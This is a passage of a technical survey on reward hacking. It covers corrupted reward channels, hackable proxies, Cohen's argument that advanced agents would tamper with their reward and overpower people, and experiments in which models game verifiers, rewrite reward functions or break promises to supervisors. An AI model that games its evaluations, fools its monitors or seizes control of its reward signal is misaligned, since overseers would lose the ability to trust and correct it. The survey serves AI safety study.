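For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour and colleagues adopt a worst-case rule. Their algorithm first explores to observe every reward it can, then treats any reward it has never observed as being as low as possible. In the three-door example, it takes the gold. They also prove a bound on how much experience the algorithm needs to get close to the best worst-case policy. This was the first such bound for monitored processes.

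Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, replace the table of average rewards with a neural network that predicts rewards in states where the monitor never shows them. With this network, a simulated plant-watering robot came close to the best policy in some problems that are formally unsolvable. The network could extrapolate wrongly and cause bad behaviour, so they added a cautious version that plans for the worst of several predicted reward functions. The observations fit the alternatives as well as they fit the network's guess, which succeeds when unmonitored plants resemble monitored ones in the ways that affect reward.

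Partial monitoring has also become more practical. The four classes carry over to games with infinitely many outcomes, provided that losses and observations are linear in some description of the actions, as *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025) recounts. *Efficient Contextual Partial Monitoring with General Function Approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) lets the evaluator see features of each case before she acts, so that she can inspect suspicious results and accept ordinary ones. Its algorithms reach the optimal rates for easy and hard games with manageable computation. In one application, a service either sends out a cheap language model's answer or pays for a stronger model's answer, and it learns whether the cheap answer was right only if it pays.

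That example assumes the stronger model is correct. If both models make the same mistake, the service records a wrong answer as right. Tampering can likewise make an inspection record a fake as genuine. Suppose the accept, reject or inspect game has a third kind of result, a fake that passes inspection. The evaluator gets the same feedback whether all results are genuine or all are fakes of this kind, so on average she rejects the same number in both cases. Each rejection is a mistake if the results are genuine, and each acceptance or inspection is a mistake if they are fake. Her regrets in the two cases again add up to at least $n$, so the game is hopeless however small the loss from inspecting.

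The usual regret guarantees also assume that outcomes don't react to the evaluator's choices. Lattimore and Szepesvári allow the worst possible sequence of outcomes, but the opponent has to fix it in advance. Balagopalan and colleagues assume that outcomes may depend on the features of a case but not on the learner's random choices. A policy in training does react, because its rewards depend on what the evaluator accepts. If she stops inspecting and the system then learns to fake its results, her regret compares her only with other responses to those fakes, and leaves out the genuine results she might have received if she had kept inspecting.

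In monitored processes, tampering breaks the assumption that the monitor is *truthful*, meaning that it shows either the true reward or nothing. Mohammedalamen and Bowling keep this assumption for the rewards their network learns from. Suppose a system removes the diamond from the vault and puts black tape over the lens. The evaluator sees no image and gives no reward, and training can fill in the zero that an empty vault received on other nights. If the system instead pastes up a picture of the diamond, it receives a 1, and the running average counts that 1 as the reward for an empty vault.

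## How much of reward hacking is an identification failure

A system that pastes up a picture of the diamond earns the reward for an intact vault, because the evaluator has only the image to go on. If most reward hacking worked this way, rewriting the scoring rule would be wasted effort, and only better observations or stronger assumptions would help. The argument that it does work this way has four premises:

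1. The reward depends only on what the evaluator observes.
2. The system can bring about two states that produce the same observation but have different outcomes.
3. The state with the worse outcome costs the system less.
4. Training finds the cheaper way to earn the same reward.

If all four hold, training moves behaviour towards the worse state.

Suppose the agent gets a reward of 10 each night a diamond is visible, minus a penalty for something like energy use. The penalty is 3 for guarding the vault and 1 for pasting up the picture, so guarding earns 7 a night and pasting earns 9. Raising the reward for a visible diamond doesn't help, because it raises the total for both by the same amount. At a reward of 100, the totals are 97 and 99.

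Before training, the camera image can be good evidence that the diamond is safe. Over 1,000 nights, the camera might show the real diamond on 891, a picture of the diamond that hides its absence on 9, and an empty pedestal on 100. Only 1% of the visible diamonds are fake, so an evaluator who sees a diamond and concludes it is safe is right 99% of the time. If each round of training multiplies the odds that a visible diamond is fake by 1.2, about half are fake after 25 rounds and about 99% after 50.

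The camera works exactly as it did before training. The image was good evidence only because the system rarely faked it, and training made it fake the image more often. The evaluator no longer sees empty pedestals, so the training looks like a success.

### A boat in plain view

A reward can depend on much less than the evaluator observes. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the goal to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. The system found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

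Anyone watching the screen could see that the boat wasn't finishing the race, so the observations identified the outcome. The fault was in the scoring rule. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a *shaping reward*, which is given along the way to make learning easier. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is *potential-based*, which means that it assigns a value $\Phi$ to every position and gives a reward of $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ for a move from $s$ to $s'$ (leaving out discounting). Under such a rule, a boat that circles back to where it started gets a total shaping reward of zero.

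It is more useful to count everything the evaluator could have consulted as an observation, including anything she knows about the policy, than to count only the score. If only the score counted, the boat case would be an identification failure, since a high score doesn't show whether the boat finished. But so would almost any badly chosen reward, and the diagnosis would no longer help anyone decide what to fix.

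Even so, newer cases can be hard to classify. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on prediction tasks with a planted shortcut. In one task, the same users or devices appear in both the training data and the public test, so an agent can look up a user's average instead of learning to predict. This improves the public score but fails on a hidden test with new users. Across all tasks, the judges classified 57.1% of final solutions as reward hacking.

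An evaluator can't tell from the public score how a program made its predictions, but might be able to tell from the program's code. Two AI judges with access to the code and logs agreed on 93.6% of runs. But they also saw the hidden test scores, so their agreement doesn't show how many of the shortcuts an evaluator could have found from the code alone.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The boat's designers used a *proxy*, a reward that stands in for the true one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when optimizing a proxy could go wrong. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The two functions are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

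$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises one reward and lowers the other. If no such pair exists, the functions are *unhackable*.

The paper's main result, as stated in its abstract, is that two reward functions can be unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random) only if one of them is constant. The theorem itself also allows two functions that rank all policies in the same order. It counts a function as constant, or *trivial*, if every policy has the same expected total reward under it.

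The proof rests on *visit counts*. Let $F^\pi(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. The expected total reward is then

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{s,a}R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a),$$

which is linear in the visit counts. In the vault, where each night is one episode, we can use the shares of nights $a$, $b$ and $c$ that end in states A, B and C. Leaving out costs, the true reward is $a$ and the observed reward is $a+c$. Take any policy that sometimes reaches all three states, and move one night in a hundred from A to C and another from B to C. The observed reward rises by 0.01 and the true reward falls by 0.01.

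Something similar works for any two reward functions that rank policies differently. Each function increases in one direction through the space of visit counts. Unless the two directions coincide, some small step raises one function and lowers the other, and because the functions are linear, the step has the same effect wherever there is room to take it. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that score close to the best, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't prevent this, because both sets still leave room for small steps in every direction.

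When the list of policies is finite, a proxy can differ from the true reward and still be unhackable. Suppose a robot can clean or skip each of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, even though it ignores the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more.

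If the robot may also act at random, even the better proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, earns 0.5 under both the proxy and the true reward, while always cleaning only the kitchen earns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any true reward and any finite list of policies whose visit counts aren't all the same, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without ranking the policies exactly as the true reward does. They construct it by gradually changing the true reward until two policies that used to differ first become equal, which removes a distinction between policies without reversing any.

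The evaluator in the robot example could look into all three rooms, so a reward can be hackable without an identification failure. But an identification failure does lead to hackability. Suppose one policy always ends in A and another always ends in C. Any rule that scores only images gives both the same reward, although their true rewards differ, so it can't rank all policies as the true reward does. By the theorem, the rule is either trivial or hackable.

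A proxy can be hackable without leading to hacking. It counts as hackable if one policy gets less proxy reward than another but more true reward, even though training may never find that policy. For example, Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

### Ambiguity that does no harm

If pasting up the picture takes 5 off the reward instead of 1, the system earns 5 a night by doing it and still earns 7 by guarding. Training then favours guarding, although the real and the fake diamond look exactly as similar as before. If pasting up the picture takes off only 1 but the picture passes for the diamond on camera on a share $p$ of nights, it earns the system $10p-1$ a night on average, which beats guarding only when $p$ is above 0.8. And if the system can't reach the lens, the ambiguity has no effect on training.

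In each of these cases the evaluator relies on a fact about the system that she can't confirm from any image. That fact can also stop being true, such as when a more capable system learns an easier way to make a picture. She still needs some assumptions, and a no-free-lunch theorem for corrupted rewards makes this precise.

Some evidence suggests that the relative difficulty of hacking and honest prediction matters in practice. Prasad and colleagues found that the rate of hacking fell from 70.7% with 100 rows of data to 52.7% with 10,000 and 47.9% with 100,000. They suggest that more data makes honest prediction easier. In the task with repeated users, the rate didn't fall this way, perhaps because looking up the average remained the easiest way to get a high score. The experiment measured the behavior of already trained agents and didn't train them on the scores.

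Training may also miss the easier option. In the example where the odds grow by a factor of 1.2, a system that never pastes up a picture starts with odds of zero, so its odds stay at zero. Even when a policy already produces both kinds of answer, the hacked share of accepted answers grows only under a condition that *Verifier Errors in RLVR* derives.

### A correlation that optimization breaks

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, think Skalse and colleagues' standard is too strict to describe a reasonable proxy. They start from a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving, and call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that the base policy reaches. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy.

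They also prove a limit on the damage. Let $\Delta$ be the change in average reward from the base policy to the new one, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the reward under the base policy, and $r$ the correlation. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

The number $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy departs from the base policy. To compute it, divide the square of each state's new share by its old share, add up the results and subtract 1. (In general the shares are of states and actions together.)

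We use the 1,000 nights before training as the base policy and again leave out costs. The correlation between image and diamond is about 0.95. Suppose a new policy eliminates the empty pedestals but still fakes 1% of the images. Its $\chi^2$ is about 0.11, and the bound guarantees that the share of nights on which the diamond is safe rises by at least 7.6 percentage points. The actual gain is 9.9 points. For a policy that pastes up the picture every night, $\chi^2$ is about 110. The bound allows a loss of up to 93 points, and the actual loss is 89.

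The evaluator gets this useful guarantee without being able to tell a real diamond from a fake. But she needs to know the correlation, which we computed knowing that 1% of the visible diamonds were fake. She can't learn that percentage from the images alone, so she would have to get it from an audit or assume it.

The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues include both hidden and visible failures. One visible failure occurred in a traffic simulator, where a policy controlled a few autonomous cars among human drivers. The proxy was average speed, and the true reward was the negative of total commute time. The optimized cars blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. An evaluator could have noticed this queue without a new sensor. The true reward fell from about −2,280 to −57,380.

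In a small grid world, a robot was supposed to water tomatoes, but the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. An evaluator who sees only this appearance can't tell watered plants from dry ones. Optimizing this proxy lowered the true reward from 5.86 to 2.35.

Penalizing departures from the base policy, as measured by $\chi^2$, raised the true reward above the base policy's in both environments, to about −1,150 in the traffic simulator and 9.17 in the grid world. However, the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward, and an evaluator who can't check the tomatoes can't choose the strength that way.

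Both failures are thus well described as a correlation that breaks down, and staying close to trusted behaviour is a remedy for both. But that description doesn't show whether the evaluator could have written a better reward from what she already observed. In the traffic example she could have, by counting the waiting time on the ramps.

### Rare states and missing criteria

Oversight can also fail because nobody checked the right case. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, models people and AI systems that exchange messages until they roughly agree on how good the possible states are. If two of them start with beliefs that differ by a small amount $\nu$, a protocol based on sampling can need on the order of $1/\nu$ samples before the first message. When the difference concerns an extremely rare state, this number can grow exponentially with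 the number of possible states. Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, and that oversight should concentrate on the cases that matter most for safety.

The sampling result doesn't by itself establish that conclusion, because a policy in training might never reach the states that nobody checked. It does describe a real problem, but one of estimation rather than identification. Suppose a visibly bad state occurs in one of every 10,000 episodes. A random sample of 1,000 episodes misses it about 90% of the time, and a sample of 30,000 misses it about 5% of the time. If training then makes the bad state common, even a small sample of new episodes will contain it. In the vault example, by contrast, collecting more images would never expose the pasted picture.

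*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) attributes the problem to evaluations that measure only some of the qualities that matter. It models a system that divides a limited amount of effort among the qualities of its work. Suppose accuracy and readability matter equally, but the evaluation measures only readability. Suppose also that the system has 100 units of effort, each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, and the system's behaviour depends half on the evaluation and half on the true goal. The system then spends 80 units on readability and 20 on accuracy, although 50 on each would be best.

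Limited effort serves as the cost premise here, since each unit spent on accuracy leaves one less for readability. Wang and Huang also argue that coverage gets worse as systems gain tools, because each interacting pair of tools adds a quality to check. If all pairs interact, 10 tools bring at least 55 qualities and 20 tools bring at least 210.

But the theorem compares the system with the best possible division of effort. In the example, the uneven division loses only about 5% of the achievable value, and the true reward needn't have fallen at any point in training. Many people would call that an imperfect system and reserve "reward hacking" for something worse.

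A broader view is that nobody can specify a reward completely, because valuing every possible state correctly would take more information than people could ever supply. Every reward is therefore an approximation, and a strong enough search will find where it is wrong. This may well be true, but it groups very different failures together. The boat's designers didn't need a complete account of human values, only a reward for finishing the race. In the vault, the evaluator already has a complete specification, which assigns 1 to state A and 0 to B and C, but she can't apply it.

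### Which cases the account covers

A case of reward hacking is an identification failure if the evaluator could not tell good states from bad ones even with unlimited observations of the same kind, unlimited time to study them and a free choice of scoring rule.

The boat, the cleaning robot and the blocked ramps are not identification failures by this test, and neither is any rare failure that is visible once somebody looks. A million-line log that nobody has time to read is not one either, since a better reader could solve the problem without another sensor. The pasted picture is an identification failure, and so are the tomatoes if the evaluator has only the view from the sprinkler. The robot hand in front of the ball counts to the extent that the original clips lacked information about depth.

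Nobody has measured how reward hacking as a whole divides between the two groups. Schroeder and colleagues sorted robot failures by hand and found that ambiguous views were the main cause in a minority of cases, both under GPT-5 and under their own model. These failures come from only one kind of task, but the same may hold more widely, at least while evaluators still misread much of what they are shown.

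## When the reward signal itself is corrupted

In the vault example, the evaluator can't tell whether an image shows a real diamond. The system in training can face a similar difficulty, because it sees the reward it receives but not whether that reward matches the true one. A system that tried to maximize true reward would have to work out which of its rewards to believe. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) asked when such a system could do this.

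They added one element to the usual Markov decision process and called the result a *corrupt reward MDP*. Each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a *corruption function* $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward:

$$\hat R(s)=C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big).$$

In a healthy state, the corruption function $C_s$ changes nothing. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot's reward sensor shorts out under the shower and shows the maximum reading, so $C_s$ turns every true reward there into 1. The boat that circles in the lagoon also fits the model, with a corruption function that raises the observed reward along the loop. "Corruption" therefore includes bad scoring rules that an evaluator could have noticed, and the theorems concern only what the system can learn from its rewards.

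The model makes the system's problem easier by assuming that the system always knows which state it is in. For example, the robot knows that it is in the shower, but it doesn't know the true reward for showering.

### A world and its mirror image

Everitt and colleagues measure a policy by its worst-case regret. This is the most true reward it could lose, compared with a policy that knows everything, in any world that the assumptions allow. Their no-free-lunch theorem (Theorem 11) allows every true reward function and every corruption function. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image:

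1. Take any world with true rewards $\dot R$ and corruption $C$. In the mirror world, actions have the same effects, but the true reward of each state is $1-\dot R(s)$, and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x)=C_s(1-x)$.
2. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, because $C^-_s(1-\dot R(s))=C_s(\dot R(s))$.
3. A policy can react only to the states and rewards it observes, so it behaves the same way in both worlds. If it earns an expected total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in the original, it earns $t-G$ in the mirror world.
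4. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can earn in the original. The highest total in the mirror world is then $t-m$. The policy's regret is $M-G$ in the original and $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$ in the mirror world.
5. These two regrets add up to $M-m$ whatever the policy does, so at least one of them is $(M-m)/2$ or more.

The difference $M-m$ is the regret of the worst policy in the original world. Choosing the world where this difference is largest gives the theorem that every policy has a worst-case regret of at least half the maximum regret.

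Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.5 when it bakes cakes. If both readings are true, baking loses 0.5 per step. In the mirror world, the shower is worth 0 and the cakes are still worth 0.5, so showering loses 0.5 per step. The robot could shower and bake for years without learning which world it is in.

The worst-case loss can be more than half the maximum. Suppose the robot can stay in any of ten rooms, all of which show the same reward. Under any policy, there is at least one room where it spends no more than a tenth of its time, and that room could be worth 1 while the others are worth 0. Its worst-case loss is therefore at least 0.9 per step, and it can keep the loss to 0.9 by visiting all the rooms equally often.

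### Two bad rooms are enough

Everitt and colleagues say the theorem isn't surprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. A better guarantee requires an assumption about how corruption connects the two, even if it only rules out functions that nobody seriously considers possible. The observed rewards alone can't confirm that assumption. Even the assumption that nothing is corrupt fits every possible set of observed rewards, as long as any true reward function is possible.

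We also can't assume that the observed reward is always close to the true one, because for the boat and the robot in the shower, the observed reward is high and the true reward is close to zero. Everitt and colleagues instead assume that the designers have made certain states safe, such as those where the system is back in the lab, and that at most $q$ of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt.

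This still isn't enough, as Theorem 16 shows for two idealized learners. One maximizes expected observed reward. The other is a Bayesian learner that maximizes expected *true* reward. It assigns a probability to every possible combination of true rewards and corruption, and updates these probabilities by treating the rewards it observes only as evidence.

Suppose ten rooms show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and at most two rooms are corrupt. The Bayesian learner can move to any room and stay there, and many of the rooms are good. After exploring, it settles in the room that seems best, say the one showing 1.0. But it would see the same rewards if that room were really worth 0.1 and the room showing 0.1 were really worth 1.0. It would then earn 0.1 per step when it could have earned 1.0. A more suspicious learner might prefer the room showing 0.9, but that room could instead be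 the one worth 0.1.

With $n$ risky states, both learners can lose $1-1/n$ per step in the long run. In a house with 1,000 rooms, two corrupt ones can make the system lose 0.999 per step. The proof for the Bayesian learner assumes only that, for some set of readings, its initial beliefs lead it to favour a single room. Almost all initial beliefs meet this condition.

This is a worst case, and a Bayesian learner with accurate beliefs about corruption could do well on average. But Everitt and colleagues point out that in their examples the corrupt states are exactly the ones the system prefers, which would be very unlikely if corruption were random.

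Both learners fail because they commit to one favourite. *Quantilization*, a method proposed by Jessica Taylor, chooses at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold. If $q$ of $n$ states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, the expected loss per step is at most

$$1-\left(1-\sqrt{q/n}\right)^2$$

with a suitable threshold. For two corrupt rooms out of 1,000, this is about 0.09.

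Everitt and colleagues tested quantilization in a small grid world with one corrupt square, which had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and up to four good squares worth 0.9 each. With four good squares, a standard learning algorithm averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. Quantilization averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one good square, it averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. The method requires no new data, but good states must outnumber corrupt ones.

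In *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) show that the problem is solvable under a different assumption, that corruption is sufficiently "spiky", meaning roughly that false rewards stand out from the rewards around them. Their algorithm found the corrupt states in two simple grid worlds and learned the best policy. The assumption might well hold when a shower short-circuits a sensor, but it might not if a system made its reports a little more misleading with each round of training.

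### Hearing about the shower in the kitchen

Another problem is that the robot learns the reward for showering only while it is in the shower. If the shower corrupts the sensor, every reading the robot gets about showering is corrupt. With *decoupled feedback*, a system in one state can receive a report about the reward of another state. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen about the reward for showering.

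Let $\hat R_s(s')$ be the reward reported for state $s'$ when the system is in state $s$. Some pairs of states may have no report. A state $s$ is now corrupt if reports received there can be false, whichever state they are about.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with two states, here called rooms 1 and 2. Each room has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one room is corrupt. With ordinary feedback, the system observes a reward of 0 in room 1 and 1 in room 2. With decoupled feedback, it receives reports about both rooms while in each one, and both times the reports give 0 for room 1 and 1 for room 2. The table shows which rooms would have to be corrupt for each possible pair of true rewards.

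| True rewards (room 1, room 2) | Corrupt under ordinary feedback | Corrupt under decoupled feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | neither | neither |
| 0, 0 | room 2 | both |
| 1, 1 | room 1 | both |
| 1, 0 | both | both |

Ordinary feedback rules out only the last row, so three possibilities remain. Decoupled feedback also rules out the second and third rows, so it identifies the true rewards.

It helped that the reports from the two rooms matched. If they had differed, the system could have inferred that one room was corrupt but not which one. By Theorem 19, the system can learn the true reward of every state, whatever the reports turn out to be, if it can receive a report on each state from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than $2q$ states, where at most $q$ are corrupt.

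A report from a safe state is correct by assumption. Among more than $2q$ reports, at most $q$ are false, so more than $q$ are true. The true reports all give the same number, so that number wins a majority vote. With $q=2$, five reports are enough, because at least three must be true. With four reports, two false ones could agree and tie with the two true ones. The same counting rule applies to physical sensors.

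The system also has to collect the reports. Everitt and colleagues assume that it can get from any state to any other, and prove that it will collect all the reports in a finite expected time even if it wanders at random. Their bound on that time is very loose. With 25 states, four actions and at most five steps on average between any two states, the bound is about 330 billion steps, though a system that planned its route would need far fewer. Once the Bayesian learner has the reports, its average regret per step shrinks towards zero (Theorem 20).

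Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only when nothing is corrupt, because each state is the only source of reports about itself. Careful human evaluations can meet it if the system receives them in a safe lab. Stories can also meet it, since they describe many situations and are available in many places.

Learning by watching a person act is less reliable, because the person's actions mostly concern nearby states. In one of the paper's examples, a system watches a person who can try to stay in place 2 or leave for place 1. The system always sees the person trying to stay, but the person ends up leaving half the time. The person may want to stay and often fail, or may want to leave and often fail while the system misreads every attempt. Both explanations predict the same observations. If the system thinks misreading is less likely, it will stay in place 2 forever, even though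 the person may want to leave.

The assumption that corrupt states are limited is most plausible for faulty sensors, because a broken sensor in the shower doesn't affect what a person says in the kitchen. It is less plausible for mistaken people. A rater who believes that a fluent report with invented figures is accurate will say so wherever the system asks her, and a majority vote will confirm her mistake. Without a limit on corruption, the system can't distinguish a world with no corrupt states from one where all states are corrupt in the same way.

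Decoupled feedback also needs an accurate description of the state being evaluated. A person in a safe lab who is told that a picture was pasted over the vault camera one night will rate that night 0. But if the system sends her only the camera image, she will rate it 1. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when the state is hidden, when the signal about the state is itself corrupt, or when the system's actions can change the corruption.

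### When the system runs the experiment

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently capable system would also investigate where its reward comes from, and that the result would be dangerous. Suppose people give the system a large reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory. It may conclude that sending the reward was itself what satisfied them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

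In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. A camera records the number, and a computer passes it to the system as reward. Two hypotheses explain all the rewards so far. The *distal* hypothesis is that reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records.

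The system can test its two hypotheses by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6 and the paper shows 1, a reward of 1 refutes the distal hypothesis. The system can then get more reward by controlling the camera's input than by improving the world. Unlike the evaluator at the vault, this system can create the case where its two hypotheses predict different observations.

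The Bayesian learner described by Everitt and colleagues could instead conclude that the true reward was still 0.6 and that the paper had corrupted the camera's reading, which also fits everything it saw. The test favours the camera explanation only if the system treats the reward it receives as correct by definition, as standard reinforcement learning algorithms do.

In the interview, Cohen lists six assumptions behind the argument and describes when some of them fail:

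1. The system forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would. A system with one narrow task may not need to.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account. Cohen has deliberately designed an agent that violates this assumption.
3. It doesn't start out with an overwhelming bias towards the distal hypothesis. A chess program probably does, because "I am rewarded for winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game.
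4. Experiments are cheap. They aren't for a system that cares only about its next few rewards.
5. Some available course of action would let it gain enough power to secure its reward. This might be false for a system that can only show text to one person in a sealed room, if it cares only about rewards it gets before that person leaves.
6. A sufficiently advanced system can beat a less capable opponent in any game that it is possible to win. Here, the opponent is people who want to stop it.

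Assumption 4 depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose the system gives the proximal hypothesis a probability $p$ and could gain $g$ per step if that hypothesis is true, with $N$ steps left. If one test would show whether the hypothesis is true, the test is worth running when it sacrifices less than $pgN$ in reward. With $p=0.01$, $g=0.1$ and a million steps left, the system should be willing to give up as much as 1,000 units of reward. With a probability of one in a billion and five steps left, almost any sacrifice is too large.

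The argument's conclusion, according to an article in The Decoder for a wider audience, is that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. A long-term planner would try to protect its reward from anything that could interrupt it, including people. This step depends on assumptions 5 and 6. Cohen expects that a system unable to take over would avoid obvious tampering, because people would shut it down and it would lose its future rewards.

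One possible remedy is to show the camera false numbers during training and press a button that marks them as not counting. Cohen replies that a slightly longer version of the proximal hypothesis would still fit the data: reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. Enough exceptions of this kind might make the hypothesis so complicated that the system never considers it, and he would like researchers to test this idea.

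### Do trained systems care about reward?

A common objection is that training on reward needn't produce a system that pursues reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these needn't include any concern for reward. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a learned model of the world. Cohen's argument concerns systems that form hypotheses about the world and plan with them, so the two arguments are partly about different systems.

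Cohen also replies more directly that a system that has to master a series of unfamiliar video games must learn what counts as success in each, and that it can learn this only from something it observes, such as the score. It could then try to manipulate whatever it treats as evidence about its goal. He accepts that a system's goal might simply be to win at chess, but he would describe that system as having a very strong bias towards the distal hypothesis. The dispute is then about assumption 3 and which biases training produces.

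Another objection is that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet few people try to maximize it. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and works only from lives that people have actually lived. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test a policy on imagined situations, so it could remove a rule of thumb that would fail in a new situation before that situation arises.

Experiments give some support to both sides. In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner cites a study in which Anthropic gradually nudged its model Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He argues that most observed reward hacking is finding unintended solutions to a task, such as writing the expected test results into a program. But he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022,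 partly because language models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins.

Ordinary behaviour can't show whether a model follows the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, or the people who designed it. The two motives lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards what the designers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents saying that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents saying the reverse.

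The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning, without safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

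Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model that learned only that the grader likes a certain coding style might adopt it because it assumed that users like it too. Giving each copy two authorities with opposing preferences makes that explanation less plausible. As a check, the researchers tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack its rewards. It shifted towards the grader's preferred style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

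These results make it harder to believe that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to what earns reward. They don't show that the models would seize control of the signal. Nor do they show that the models value reward for its own sake, since a model might follow the grader to protect some other goal. Cohen's argument also requires a model to discover the grader's preferences by experiment, whereas these models learned them from the documents.

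Højmark and colleagues warn that more varied training may not remove the tendency. If developers add cases where an old grader rewarded the wrong thing, and correct the grader for those cases, then a model that does what the designers want and a model that correctly predicts the new grader will both get full reward on them.

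## Verifiers that accept wrong answers, and what audits add

Many of the graders used to train language models are ordinary programs. For example, a grader may run a model's code against a set of tests or check its final answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution. An answer that passes earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0. Training a model on these rewards is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), and the grading program is called the *verifier*.

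A verifier usually checks less than the evaluator cares about. Code can pass every test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies two cruder examples. In one, a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it learns to change the target in its solution file. In the other, a model writes its own version of the function that runs the tests, and the grader uses that version.

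In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin sort answers into three groups: correct answers ($G$), wrong answers that the verifier accepts ($H$, or *hacks*), and rejected answers ($N$). They assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and let $q$ be the *hacked share*, the proportion of accepted answers that are hacks. Training raises $p$, and the reward does not depend on $q$.

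A rising hacked share doesn't always mean the model is getting worse. Suppose acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the hacked share of accepted answers rises from 20% to 30%. Correct answers then rise from 48% to 56% of all answers. If the hacked share had risen to 50%, this would be reward hacking, because correct answers would have fallen to 40% while acceptance rose.

### When the hacked share grows

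Moya and colleagues idealize training as a smooth movement of the model's parameters in the direction $g$ that raises acceptance fastest. For each group $S$, let $s_S$ be the gradient of the logarithm of that group's probability, which is the direction that raises this probability fastest in proportional terms. The hacked share grows exactly when

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0.$$

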